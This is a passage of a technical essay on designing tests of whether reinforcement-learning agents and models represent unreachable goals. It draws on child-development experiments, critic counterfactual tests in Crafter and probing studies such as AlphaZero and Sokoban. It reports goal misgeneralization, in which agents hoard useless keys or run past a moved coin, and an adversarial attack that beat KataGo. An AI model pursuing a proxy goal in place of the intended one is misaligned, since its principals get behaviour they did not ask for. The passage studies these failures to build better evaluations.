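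To separate these explanations, they had another group of three-year-olds throw one container away and keep whatever was in the other two. A child who believes that one member of the pair is empty should throw that one away, while a child who picks sides at random should throw away the single container half the time. A third group threw one container away and then picked one of the remaining two. A child who understands that the remaining member of the pair *might* be empty should now prefer the single container, while a child who believes that both contain a prize should have no preference. There were 24 children in each group. Children asked to throw a container away nearly always chose a member of the pair, but those who then picked between the remaining two did so at chance.

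Averages can hide different strategies. In the original task the three-year-olds chose the single container about 60 per cent of the time. That is what one would expect if 80 per cent of them were choosing between two believed prizes and 20 per cent understood the situation:

$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1=0.6$$

But we would also expect this if 60 per cent of the children chose among all three containers at random and 40 per cent understood, since $0.6\times\tfrac13+0.4\times1=0.6$. Leahy and colleagues used individual children's scores to distinguish the two mixtures. The first fitted the scores closely ($p=0.90$) and the second did not ($p=0.001$). Leahy's doctoral dissertation, *The wisdom of "might"* (2023), estimates that no two-year-olds, about a fifth of three-year-olds and perhaps half of four-year-olds use concepts of possibility in such tasks.

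Leahy, Vivanco and colleagues (2025), in *Calculating probabilities from imagined possibilities*, replaced the single choice with a graded measure. Participants placed three cushions to catch a ball that would fall through a set of obstacles. Someone who imagines only one path should stack all three cushions in one bin and, over many trials, choose each bin about as often as the ball lands there. A gambler who knows the odds would also stack them, but always in the most likely bin. As groups, 31 four-year-olds and 40 adults distributed their cushions similarly, but a model fitted to each person's choices classed 16 of the children as imagining one outcome and 12 as imagining many, and 30 of the adults as imagining many. The 16 children also did no better than 50 per cent on a version of the three-container task.

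A set of agents trained from different random starting points is equivalent to a group of children. If half the agents pass every trial and the other half pass each trial with probability 0.5, the average score is 75 per cent, although no agent has that success rate. A single agent's score also needs careful interpretation, because many policies choose actions probabilistically. A score of 60 per cent could come from a policy that assigns probability 0.6 to the right action on every trial.

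### Passing by arithmetic

Leahy and colleagues note that choosing the single container maximises expected reward, which makes the task nearly useless for testing an agent trained to maximise expected reward. If each prize is worth 1, the single container has an expected value of 1 and each member of the pair has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent picks the single one. If it has to throw one away, discarding a member of the pair leaves $1+0.5=1.5$, while discarding the single container leaves exactly 1, because the pair is certain to contain one prize. The final choice between two containers is again 1 against 0.5.

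The table shows how often a participant of each kind should choose wisely. The last row counts only trials in which the participant had first thrown away a member of the pair.

| Task | Picks a side at random | Takes one imagined outcome as fact | Marks outcomes as merely possible | Maximises expected reward | Three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of three | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
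| Throw one away | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Pick one of the remaining two | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The third and fourth columns are identical. The agent can learn from past trials that a container filled on its own always held a reward and that each member of a pair held one half the time, without imagining any outcome, let alone marking one as possible. Leahy and Carey make the same point about looking for lost keys, where it is enough to remember how often the keys have turned up in each place. The forked tube has the same weakness. Covering both exits yields an average reward of 1 and covering one yields 0.5, so an agent with two hands would learn to use both.

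The tasks are informative about young children because the children don't maximise expected reward, and their errors show what they are doing instead. To get similar information from an agent, a tester has to make the options equal in value.

Rooms A and C from the earlier comparison already do this, since they have the same value although A's goal is sealed off and C's door opens 11 per cent of the time. An agent that simply chose between them would show little, because even one that understood both rooms perfectly would have no reason to prefer either. It needs a decision that depends on the difference. Suppose it has ten tokens, each of which buys one more attempt at an obstacle, and it has learned to use them on something unrelated, such as jammed drawers. In room C, ten independent attempts succeed with probability

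$$1-0.89^{10}\approx0.69$$

They never do in room A. An agent that represents the first goal as unreachable should spend its tokens in room C. An agent that has only the two values, learned before tokens existed, has no basis for choosing where to spend them.

An agent might pass this test by estimating the chance of success and treating 0 as just a very small number. To check, the tester can add a room whose door opens 1 per cent of the time and offer 300 tokens. The chance of getting through at least once is then about 95 per cent, while 300 attempts on a sealed room are still worthless. An agent that rounds 1 per cent down to impossible will miss the opportunity.

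### Improbable is not impossible

Young children make this last mistake in conversation. In 2007, Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged four to eight, and 16 adults, whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. The children correctly said that impossible events could not happen, but they often said the same of events that were merely improbable. Leahy and Carey report that four-year-olds deny the possibility of a polka-dotted aeroplane as readily as that of eating lightning for dinner, and say that pickle-flavoured ice cream would require magic.

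Low probability alone doesn't cause the mistake. When a container holds ten blue marbles and one red one, four-year-olds correctly say that a marble drawn from it could be red but couldn't be yellow. Shtulman and Carey suggested that children try to imagine circumstances in which an event would happen and, when they fail, conclude that it is impossible.

An agent that has never seen anyone cross a flood may make a similar error, or the reverse one if it has never seen a flood stop anyone. A test set should therefore cross familiarity with possibility. It needs familiar and unfamiliar obstacles that block the way, and familiar and unfamiliar ones that look as if they might but don't. Without the last kind, an agent that gives up at anything new gets a perfect score for recognising unfamiliar dead ends. (The same confusion can arise in language models, which learn from how often people write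 about things.)

The form of the answer also matters. A child who says that something can't happen may only mean that it doesn't. In experiments that avoided spoken judgements, two- and three-year-olds learned more after seeing an impossible event than after an improbable one, so they seem to register some difference even at that age.

### Failures that success had hidden

An agent's score on its training task often doesn't show what the agent has learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give an example involving something close to futility in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as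 many keys as chests, where half the keys had no use.

The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys had no chest to open. It sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed its inventory. An agent that represented keys as a means of opening chests should have stopped collecting them once it had enough. Langosco and colleagues describe what it learned as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They report its falling returns but not how often it picked up surplus keys, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

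A low score can mean that an agent competently pursued the wrong thing, or that it lacked capability and got stuck or acted at random. In one game, a coin always lay at the far right of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent usually avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Testers should therefore check how many training cases broke a correlation like the one between the coin and its position, since a few can be enough to change what the agent learns.

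A tester can set two cues against each other. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape. To separate the appearance of a locked door from actually being blocked, a tester can use a door that looks locked but stands ajar and an open doorway with a wall behind it.

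#### A language model and a useless key

A language-model agent can make a milder version of the same mistake. In 2026, researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate text-based grids. When a locked door stood between it and the goal, it fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. A test that scored only whether the model reached the goal would have missed this. In a third layout, it could choose between two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. It took that path 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key. The researchers suspect that the model learned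 from its training text that keys in games are worth having.

Other checks went better. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was evidently not relying on incidental features of the layout.

To find the reasons for the model's mistakes, the same researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from its activations. A linear probe got about 39 per cent of the cells right and a small neural network about 70 per cent. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but were vague about walls. When the researchers treated each decoded map as what the model believed, 58 per cent of its mistakes were the best move on that map. On this reading, the model often made mistakes because it misperceived the grid, not because it pursued the goal poorly.

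That figure needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often shorten the route, so many mistakes would look correct by chance even on an irrelevant map. The highest rate, 88 per cent, came from small and medium grids with few walls, where such chance matches are most likely. Comparing each mistake with a map decoded from a different grid would show how much of the effect exceeds chance. A probe that is itself a neural network may also reconstruct part of the map on its own, and the researchers describe their results as largely correlational.

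The model's written reasoning also changed what the probes could recover. The maps were 75 per cent accurate before the reasoning and 60 per cent accurate after it, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 40 to 54 per cent. So whether a tester finds that the model represents the walls can depend on when they probe it. The researchers had also shown a larger model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, only part of the grid. It sometimes walked into dead ends it had already discovered, and they could not tell whether it lacked the ability or wasn't pursuing the goal.

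#### Strong players, strange positions

The best-known hidden failure comes from Go. A group of stones is dead if its owner can't prevent its capture, so recognising a dead group means recognising a kind of impossibility. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. Its main method was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly encircle the ring. KataGo played on as if the group were safe until the stones could no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

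KataGo's developer added positions with rings of stones to its training. In 2024, some of the researchers behind the original attack tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Each defence made the original attack less effective, but newly trained attackers still beat all three. KataGo had correctly evaluated ordinary groups in millions of games, but almost none of those games contained a ring, so passing millions more tests on ordinary groups would not have revealed the weakness.

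Testers can also simplify a task instead of using unusual positions. Quentin Delfosse and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents trained on Atari video games did much worse on simplified versions of them. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should make the game easier, but agents that have learned to predict the ball's path from the opponent's position play worse. People cope with such changes without practice. Simplification is useful in testing because an agent can't plausibly fail because the task was too hard.

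### Reading a failure

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, an agent may represent a dead end and still walk into it because it misread the image, forgot what it had seen, chose a random action, or wouldn't end up worse off. The last reason may well explain the Hex agent's wasted moves.

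Leahy and Carey dismiss explanations that blame a failure on performance demands unless the explanation names a specific demand that can be tested, because otherwise any failure could be excused. Some argue that three-year-olds fail the three-container task because it overloads their memory. Leahy later removed that load by using marbles and transparent channels, which kept everything the children needed to know in view. The children made the better choice 61 per cent of the time, the same as before.

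Making a task easier can also mislead. In a related task with two pairs of containers, the experimenter hides a prize in each pair and shows that one container is empty. The child should then choose the other container in that pair, which must hold a prize. Children under three did well on a modified version, which seemed to show that they already had the relevant concepts. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* But the same modifications didn't help with the simpler three-container task, and the advantage on the four-container task disappeared with more trials. If the modifications had revealed an existing ability, it should have appeared in both tasks.

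The dispute is still open. *Thinking about possibilities* describes evidence from pupil measurements that 14-month-old infants represent two incompatible possibilities at once. It also describes the suggestion that older children fail because they plan poorly. Alternatively, infants may have some implicit access to both possibilities but be unable to reason with them. The same question would arise for a network whose activations distinguish dead ends that its policy ignores.

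### Reading a pass

The usual rule for interpreting a pass is Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 advice not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty where a lower one would do. For example, when toddlers of 23 months see that the first of two cups is empty, they look in the second. They may have reasoned that the prize must be there, but Mody and Carey (2016) point out in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood* that they may simply be avoiding the empty cup.

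A later version of the four-container task was designed to make that shortcut fail. The experimenter visibly removes the prize from one container. The other container in that pair must then be empty too, so the child should switch to the other pair. A child who only avoids the emptied container and picks its partner gets nothing. The best way to test a simpler explanation is usually a case like this, where the shortcut leads to the wrong action.

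Morgan's canon has a firmer basis for artificial agents than for animals. We know that an agent trained with a critic learned value estimates, because the training procedure produced them. A concept would be something extra. But the canon is only a rule for choosing between explanations when both fit. Morgan later added that it doesn't rule out the higher explanation where there is independent evidence for it, and probes and interventions may provide that evidence.

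The claim that an agent "only learned values" must also be specific enough to be wrong. Any fixed policy is optimal under some set of rewards, such as a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy does. A sceptic who can choose the rewards after seeing the behaviour can therefore explain any behaviour. The tester should use the rewards the agent trained on and write down in advance what estimates of those rewards predict.

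### A design checklist

1. For each case, write down what every rival explanation predicts, and discard the cases where they all agree.
2. Calculate the values under the training rewards. Keep cases where the values are equal but reachability differs, or where they favour the wrong action.
3. Give the agent something to lose by choosing wrongly. If a wasted move costs nothing, don't count wasted moves as failures.
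4. Pair every impossible case with one that looks almost the same but is possible, and include doors that open only rarely.
5. Use both familiar and unfamiliar obstacles, and search the training data for cases that break the correlation the test relies on.
6. Teach any new tool, such as a token, on unrelated obstacles. Then freeze the weights, and report the first trial separately in case the agent's memory lets it learn during the test.
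7. Rotate, recolour and simplify the scenes. None of these changes should affect the answer.
8. Run the policy with and without search, and with and without random choice of actions.
9. Train several agents and report each one's score. With 100 cases, a pass rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 10 points either way.
10. Before blaming a failure on perception, memory or planning, remove that demand and repeat the test.
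11. After a pass, have someone else look for failures, ideally by training an opponent or a program to search for them.

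## Counterfactual tests of an agent's value estimates

A behavioural test shows only what an agent does in the situations it is put in. If the agent has a critic, a tester can also read off a value estimate for any input, including a scene that differs from a real one in a single detail. In a counterfactual test, the tester changes one detail and records how the network's output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) recommended such tests as a check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to influence an agent. It proposed turning each claim based on a map into a falsifiable hypothesis, then altering the game to test it. Naderi and colleagues used counterfactual tests on the critic of their Crafter agent.

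### Expected orderings

The tester selects states by some rule and makes several versions of each by changing one or two features. The tester then uses knowledge of the game to determine which version should have the highest value. The score is the percentage of states where the critic's estimates follow the expected ordering.

Hafner introduced Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). Matthews, Beukman and colleagues rebuilt it in *Craftax* (2024) as Craftax-Classic, which runs about 250 times faster. The agent can receive the nearby map, its inventory and its bodily levels as a list of 1,345 numbers, so a tester can delete a pickaxe and leave everything else unchanged. Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 100 billion steps. They tested a copy saved at 10 billion steps, when improvement had begun to slow, and recorded 10,000 new episodes with it.

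The diamond test used the moments just before the agent first collected a diamond, when it was facing the diamond and carrying the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. The test compared four versions of each state, made by keeping or deleting the pickaxe and by keeping the visible diamonds or replacing them with stone. The version with both the pickaxe and the diamonds should have the highest value. The comparison left out 21 states where the agent carried the materials for another iron pickaxe. The iron test had the same design with a stone pickaxe, and the plant test compared a ripe plant with an unripe one.

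The inventory test was meant to explain why the critic's estimates start high and fall almost to zero as the agent completes its achievements, although the agent has no memory and no list of what it has done. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was using the inventory to measure progress. They took one observation from a fifth of the way through each episode and another from four fifths of the way through, and swapped the inventories. If they were right, the estimate for either scene should be lower with the later inventory.

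The last two tests measured how much a visible lake or cow adds to the estimate when health is 2 or 9 and the level of water or food is 0 or 9. The lake or cow should add most when health and the level of water or food are both low.

| Test | Expected ordering | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe above the other three versions | 25% | 95.61% of 3,483 states |
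| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe above the other three versions | 25% | 87.67% of 6,567 states |
| Plant | Ripe above unripe | 50% | 99.31% of 1,883 states |
| Inventory | Later inventory below earlier one in both scenes | 25% | 89.06% of 10,000 pairs |
| Water | Lake adds most, and more than zero, at low health and low water | 23% | 82.25% of 9,473 states |
| Food | Cow adds most, and more than zero, at low health and low food | 23% | 83.24% of 9,692 states |

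The chance column assumes that the critic ranks the versions at random. Each of four versions has a one in four chance of ranking first, and when two are compared, each has a one in two chance of ranking higher. For water and food, the right combination has a one in four chance of adding the most, and the largest of four random effects has a 15 in 16 chance of being above zero, so the chance of both is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac{15}{16}\approx0.23$.

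### What the percentages add

All six results are far above chance, but random ranking is a weak baseline. A critic is a fixed function, so it tends to repeat the same mistake in similar states. An untrained network that happened to respond positively to the numbers that stand for diamonds and for pickaxes could pass in nearly every state, while one that responded negatively to either could fail in nearly every state. About one untrained network in four would therefore score close to 100 per cent by luck. The narrow confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.92 to 96.27 per cent, reflects variation between states from a single trained agent.

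Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because when Naderi and colleagues repeated the tests on copies of the agent saved during training, the scores rose as the agent became successful at collecting the relevant item. The critic evidently learned something from those rewards, but we can't tell what it learned from the percentages alone.

A critic could pass the diamond test without connecting diamonds to pickaxes at all. Suppose it adds 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe, whether or not the other is present. Relative to the version with neither, its estimates are 0.1 for the pickaxe, 0.5 for the diamond and 0.6 for both. The version with both always wins. Yet Naderi and colleagues wanted to exclude exactly this kind of critic, one that raises its estimate for a diamond the agent can't mine. A better test asks whether the diamond adds more when the agent has the pickaxe:

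$$V(\text{diamond, pickaxe})-V(\text{stone, pickaxe})>V(\text{diamond, none})-V(\text{stone, none})$$

For the additive critic, both sides are 0.5, so it fails the test. The inventory result makes an additive critic less likely, because tools usually seem to lower the estimate. However, the researchers don't report the iron pickaxe's effect separately.

The water and food tests do compare differences. In 98.47 per cent of states tested at low health, a lake added more to the estimate when the agent was out of water than when it had plenty. The corresponding figure for cows was 99.82 per cent, and chance would give 50. This is the study's best evidence that the critic combines features rather than just adding them up. Low health made less difference. In 85.63 per cent of states where the agent was out of water, a lake added more at low health than at full health.

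Another weakness of the diamond, iron and plant tests is that a critic could pass all three by giving low estimates to anything unusual, because the real scene is always expected to get a higher estimate than the edited ones. The inventory test avoids this because the real version should get the higher estimate in the early scene and the edited version should get it in the late scene. Testers could fix the diamond test by starting from scenes without a diamond and adding one.

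### From diamonds and pickaxes to collectability

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic "has learned the concept of diamond collectability". But a much narrower detector, which responds when a diamond is in front of the agent and an iron pickaxe is in its inventory, would also pass the diamond test and the stricter comparison of differences. Further changes to the scene could distinguish that detector from a general representation of what the agent can obtain.

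One change is to surround a distant diamond with water and vary whether the agent carries any stone, with no other stone in view. In Hafner's code, the player can't walk on water but can place stone on it and cross. The narrow detector would respond the same way in both cases, but a representation of what the agent can obtain should differ between them if the agent learned to build crossings in training. The published test doesn't cover this, and Naderi and colleagues note that it concerns diamonds the agent can collect immediately, not distant ones.

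Another test is to mix tools and ores, such as giving the agent a stone pickaxe in front of a diamond. This would expose a critic that responds to any pickaxe near any ore. But the critic saw each correct pairing many times in training, so it could have learned them one by one. To test recombination, the tester would need a new ore that, like diamond, requires an iron pickaxe. In training, the agent could learn that a stone pickaxe fails on this ore, but it would never mine it. If the critic's estimate then rose only when an iron pickaxe was present, the critic would have extended the rule to a pairing that had never been rewarded.

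The most revealing change is to put a diamond in the agent's inventory. Only the first diamond in an episode earns a reward, so an accurate critic should hardly raise its estimate for a second one, even though it is just as collectable. The critic's output therefore tracks whether collecting something is rewarded, and can't by itself show whether the network represents that collecting it is possible. The critic's estimates for stone also fail to follow collectability. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic usually gives a lower value to stone with a wood pickaxe than to stone without one, although the pickaxe is what makes the stone collectable. They attribute this to the influence of the inventory and the abundance of stone. If the network has a separate representation of collectability, a tester will have to look for it in the activations.

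None of these tests involves an impossible goal, either. An agent without an iron pickaxe can usually make one, and an unripe plant ripens. Ripening takes just over 300 steps in Hafner's code. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away is worth only $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$ of its full amount, so delay alone could explain why ripe plants score higher.

These results fit one of the five explanations for stopping, a value estimate that generalises well. They don't show whether the critic's rules affect the agent's choices, because a PPO policy doesn't use the critic when it acts.

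### The lava episodes

In the 10,000 recorded episodes, the agent collected a diamond 35.0 per cent of the time, and 69.0 per cent of episodes ended in lava. The share ending in lava was 78.0 per cent when the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2 per cent when it hadn't. Just before entering the lava, the agent had a negative value estimate in 71.84 per cent of cases and full health in 57.2 per cent. In 99.2 per cent of these cases, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below, out of 9.

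Naderi and colleagues explain the lava walks with a formula for an agent that has full health and no achievements left. If it loses a health point at step $D$ and regains it at a later step $U$, the two events are worth

$$-0.1\gamma^{D-1}+0.1\gamma^{U-1}=-0.1\gamma^{D-1}\left(1-\gamma^{U-D}\right)$$

The result is always negative, because the loss comes first and discounting shrinks the gain more. A loss at step 1 and a recovery at step 11 give the $-0.0096$ worked out earlier. Recovery can take 26 steps in Hafner's code, which would make the result about $-0.023$. Since this agent can't gain health without losing some first, no future has a higher discounted return than the 0 it gets from lava.

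Thirst and hunger threaten a much larger loss. In Hafner's code, an agent that has run out of water loses a health point about every 16 steps. If it starts with full health and never drinks, the whole decline is worth

$$-0.1\sum_{k=1}^{9}0.99^{16k-1}\approx-0.44$$

Nearly all the agents that entered lava were low on at least one necessity, so this decline probably influenced the policy more than the small net loss from losing and regaining a point. It also helps explain why agents without a diamond walked into lava. Even a diamond the agent was certain to collect in 300 steps would add only about 0.05, which may not outweigh the risks of staying alive to look for it.

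The arithmetic doesn't explain every case. More than a quarter of the estimates just before lava were not negative. Over 40 per cent of the agents were below full health and could have gained reward by healing. A health point regained on the 26th step is worth $0.1\times0.99^{25}\approx0.078$. Some of these walks may have been accidents, since the policy is partly random. Naderi and colleagues also don't report how often food, water or energy was low at other times late in an episode. If it usually was, the 99.2 per cent would be weak evidence about why the agent chose lava.

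#### What lava costs

The explanation depends on how the game implements lava. Hafner's original code sets health to zero when the player enters lava, which gives an agent with full health a reward of $-0.9$. An agent dying of thirst loses the same nine health points gradually, so the total is only $-0.44$ after discounting, and lava is the worse choice.

Naderi and colleagues report that lava carried no penalty in Craftax-Classic. Matthews and colleagues don't mention lava in their list of differences from the original, but EnvPool's *Craftax*, the documentation for another version of the software, lists death and lava as separate ways for an episode to end. This is consistent with lava ending the episode without reducing health. One test of the explanation would be to penalise the agent for the health it loses in lava and change nothing else in Craftax-Classic. If the arithmetic is right,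 the agent should then walk into lava much less often.

#### The penalty for dying

Lava is worth $-2$ to the agent that Naderi and colleagues trained with a penalty for dying. An agent that never drinks again still dies, but about 144 steps later, so its future is worth

$$-0.44-2\times0.99^{143}\approx-0.92$$

Even certain death from thirst is better than lava for this agent, and reaching the time limit avoids the penalty altogether. The new agent also collected diamonds and ate plants much more often. The penalty may not fully explain this, because the two training runs also differed in their learning rates, which control how much each update changes the network. The new agent's learning rate fell steadily to the end of its 10 billion steps, while the original agent's had fallen by only about a tenth after the same number of steps. In the full Craftax game, Matthews and colleagues saw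 reward rise faster near the end of both 1-billion-step and 10-billion-step runs, and attributed this to the falling learning rate.

### "Depression" and "meaning"

Naderi and colleagues discuss the lava walks under the heading "Agent's search for meaning". They compare the agent with successful people who become depressed after achieving everything they wanted, and with Viktor Frankl's account of concentration camp prisoners who had lost all sense of meaning. They argue that more capable agents will need a deeper meaning to their existence than external reward.

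The experiment doesn't support this. The lava walks stopped when the researchers added another external reward, a negative one. The original agent's low estimates were also reasonable, because the game rewards each achievement only once and the agent had already collected most of the rewards. In the episode they plot, the estimate rises again when the agent finds a diamond. A critic whose estimates stayed low even when large rewards were within easy reach would be a better candidate for the word "depressed". A tester could look for one by comparing the estimates with the agent's actual returns.

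### Running the test, and how it misleads

The same comparison would improve the counterfactual test. Craftax makes the whole state of the game available as a single object, so a tester can edit the game as well as the agent's observation, run the policy many times from there, and average the discounted returns. The average shows what the critic's estimate should be for that policy, which makes the test less dependent on an expert's judgement. The tester should also make some edits that ought not to matter, such as moving a distant tree, to see how much the estimate shifts anyway. One network can pass by luck, so the tester should repeat the whole test on several trained agents and some untrained ones.

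Some edits create combinations that the game never produces. A Crafter player never loses a tool, so in training a missing stone pickaxe always meant that the reward for making one was still available. When the iron test deletes the pickaxe, it is reasonable for the critic to predict that reward again, although the agent has already received it. The critic's predictions may therefore be sensible in some of the 12 per cent of states that count as failures. For other edits, there may be no sensible prediction. Hafner's code requires a stone pickaxe for mining iron, even if the player has an iron one. Since the player can't get an iron pickaxe without first owning a stone one, this situation never arises in play, and an expert who didn't know the code would probably write down the wrong ordering.

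Other combinations are possible but so rare that the critic has had little chance to learn about them. Swapping an early inventory into a late scene can leave an agent with no tools deep in a tunnel that it would have needed a pickaxe to dig. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) used a neural network to generate altered game screens, and 30 people without expertise in machine learning found them realistic enough to improve their understanding of the agent. But a scene can look realistic to people and still be unlike anything in the agent's training. A more direct check is to search the recorded episodes, which contain over 9 million steps, for real states close to the edited one. Naderi and colleagues also point out that the stone they substituted for diamonds can itself be mined, so the test should be repeated with a different replacement.

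Choosing the ordering after seeing the estimates is the easiest way to get a misleading result. Four versions of a scene can be ranked in 24 ways, and a critic with any consistent bias will follow one of them much more often than chance. A tester who sees the estimates first can always find that ranking and then think of a rule of the game to justify it. The tester should write down every ordering before running the critic, and report the orderings that fail, along with their success rates. Naderi and colleagues mention that stone didn't behave like diamond and iron, but don't say how often.

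## Probing activations and ruling out value as the explanation

If a network records that a goal is out of reach, separately from its value estimate, a probe may be able to find that record in the activations. Sokoban suits this test because a program can prove which boards are unsolvable.

### Building the probe

The tester first labels boards as solvable or unsolvable. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a solver the tester could use. It records the positions of the player and boxes, and searches move sequences from shortest to longest. If such a search runs out of new states without finding a solution, the board is unsolvable. But this solver also stops after a set number of states and discards any board it hasn't solved by then. That is harmless for producing solvable puzzles, but a tester who labelled the discarded boards "unsolvable" would mislabel some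 that are only difficult. With 64 open squares and four boxes, there are at most about 38 million states, so a complete search is practical.

It is better to take solvable and unsolvable boards from the same layout, such as the boards just before and just after a push that traps a box. If the tester took unsolvable boards from an agent's failures, most might come from hard levels, and the probe might learn to detect hard levels instead. The agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), for example, solved 99.3 per cent of ordinary test levels but only 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies a similar control to language-model agents by measuring how well a predictor separates successful from failed runs within a single task.

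Next, the tester runs the network on each board and saves the activations of every layer. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, each of three layers has 64 numbers for each of 100 squares, or 6,400 in all. A separate linear probe for each layer turns the activations $h$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{unsolvable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but not the agent's own weights. With 6,400 weights, a probe can fit a few thousand boards perfectly even if their labels are random, so the tester adds a penalty for large weights and scores the probe only on boards not used in training.

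Those boards must also come from layouts the probe hasn't seen. A Sokoban episode can last 120 steps, and once a box is permanently stuck off its target, every later board in the episode is unsolvable. A random split would put near-copies of one board, with the same label, into both the training set and the test set. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by using different layouts for its training and test puzzles. Leaving one kind of dead end out of training, such as pairs of boxes stuck against a wall, would also test whether a probe trained on the others detects it.

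### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of this kind. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concept in its network would be one it had found on its own. The researchers defined a concept as anything a program can calculate from a position. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For every concept, they trained sparse linear probes at each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points in its training, using positions from 100,000 human games.

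Many concepts became easier to detect after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Probes for the threat of checkmate became more accurate from block to block, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible replies without any search. In well-trained networks, probes for imbalances between the two sides' pieces were most accurate at an early block and much less accurate later, so a tester who probed only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

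From the tenth block on, probes could also explain more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. This is little evidence of concepts as distinct from value, because the score is itself an estimate of who is winning, and AlphaZero trains its value output to predict the winner. The probe's errors were more informative. In all 12 of the extreme cases where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score for a position ignores such exchanges because its search handles them, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

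*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reversed the procedure by extracting concepts from AlphaZero that nobody had named. It kept those that another AI agent could learn and that differed from what human games contain, then had four leading grandmasters study example positions. Its search covered only sparse linear directions in the activations. This approach is useful for discovering concepts a network has learned, but a tester looking for a concept of impossibility has to name that property in advance.

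### Controls and the mistakes they catch

A probe may succeed because the property is already obvious in the input. For example, on a Sokoban board surrounded by walls, a single input number indicates whether there is a box in the outermost corner. To check for this in chess, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw position. Simple piece counts were as easy to detect there as anywhere in the network. No layer can contain more information about the board than the input does, so the comparison measures how much more accessible the network has made that information.

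A probe might also succeed because of the network's structure alone, with no contribution from training. Random layers combine the inputs in many ways, and some combinations happen to be useful. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents on small chess boards. On the 6-by-6 board, probes could detect a material advantage and an available checkmate before training. They attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input forward. The result was different for Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of Othello moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used a program to label each square as empty, black or white and trained probes to recover the board from the activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that such probes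 fail on a randomly initialised network, so the board representation came from training.

A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

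A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way to restrain probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Selectivity can change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

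Simple probes can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves Sudokus and mazes. In one of the network's two internal states, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by up to 17.4 points, with the gains concentrated on whether the start and the goal are connected. A tester probing for unsolvability should probably train both kinds, each with its own control.

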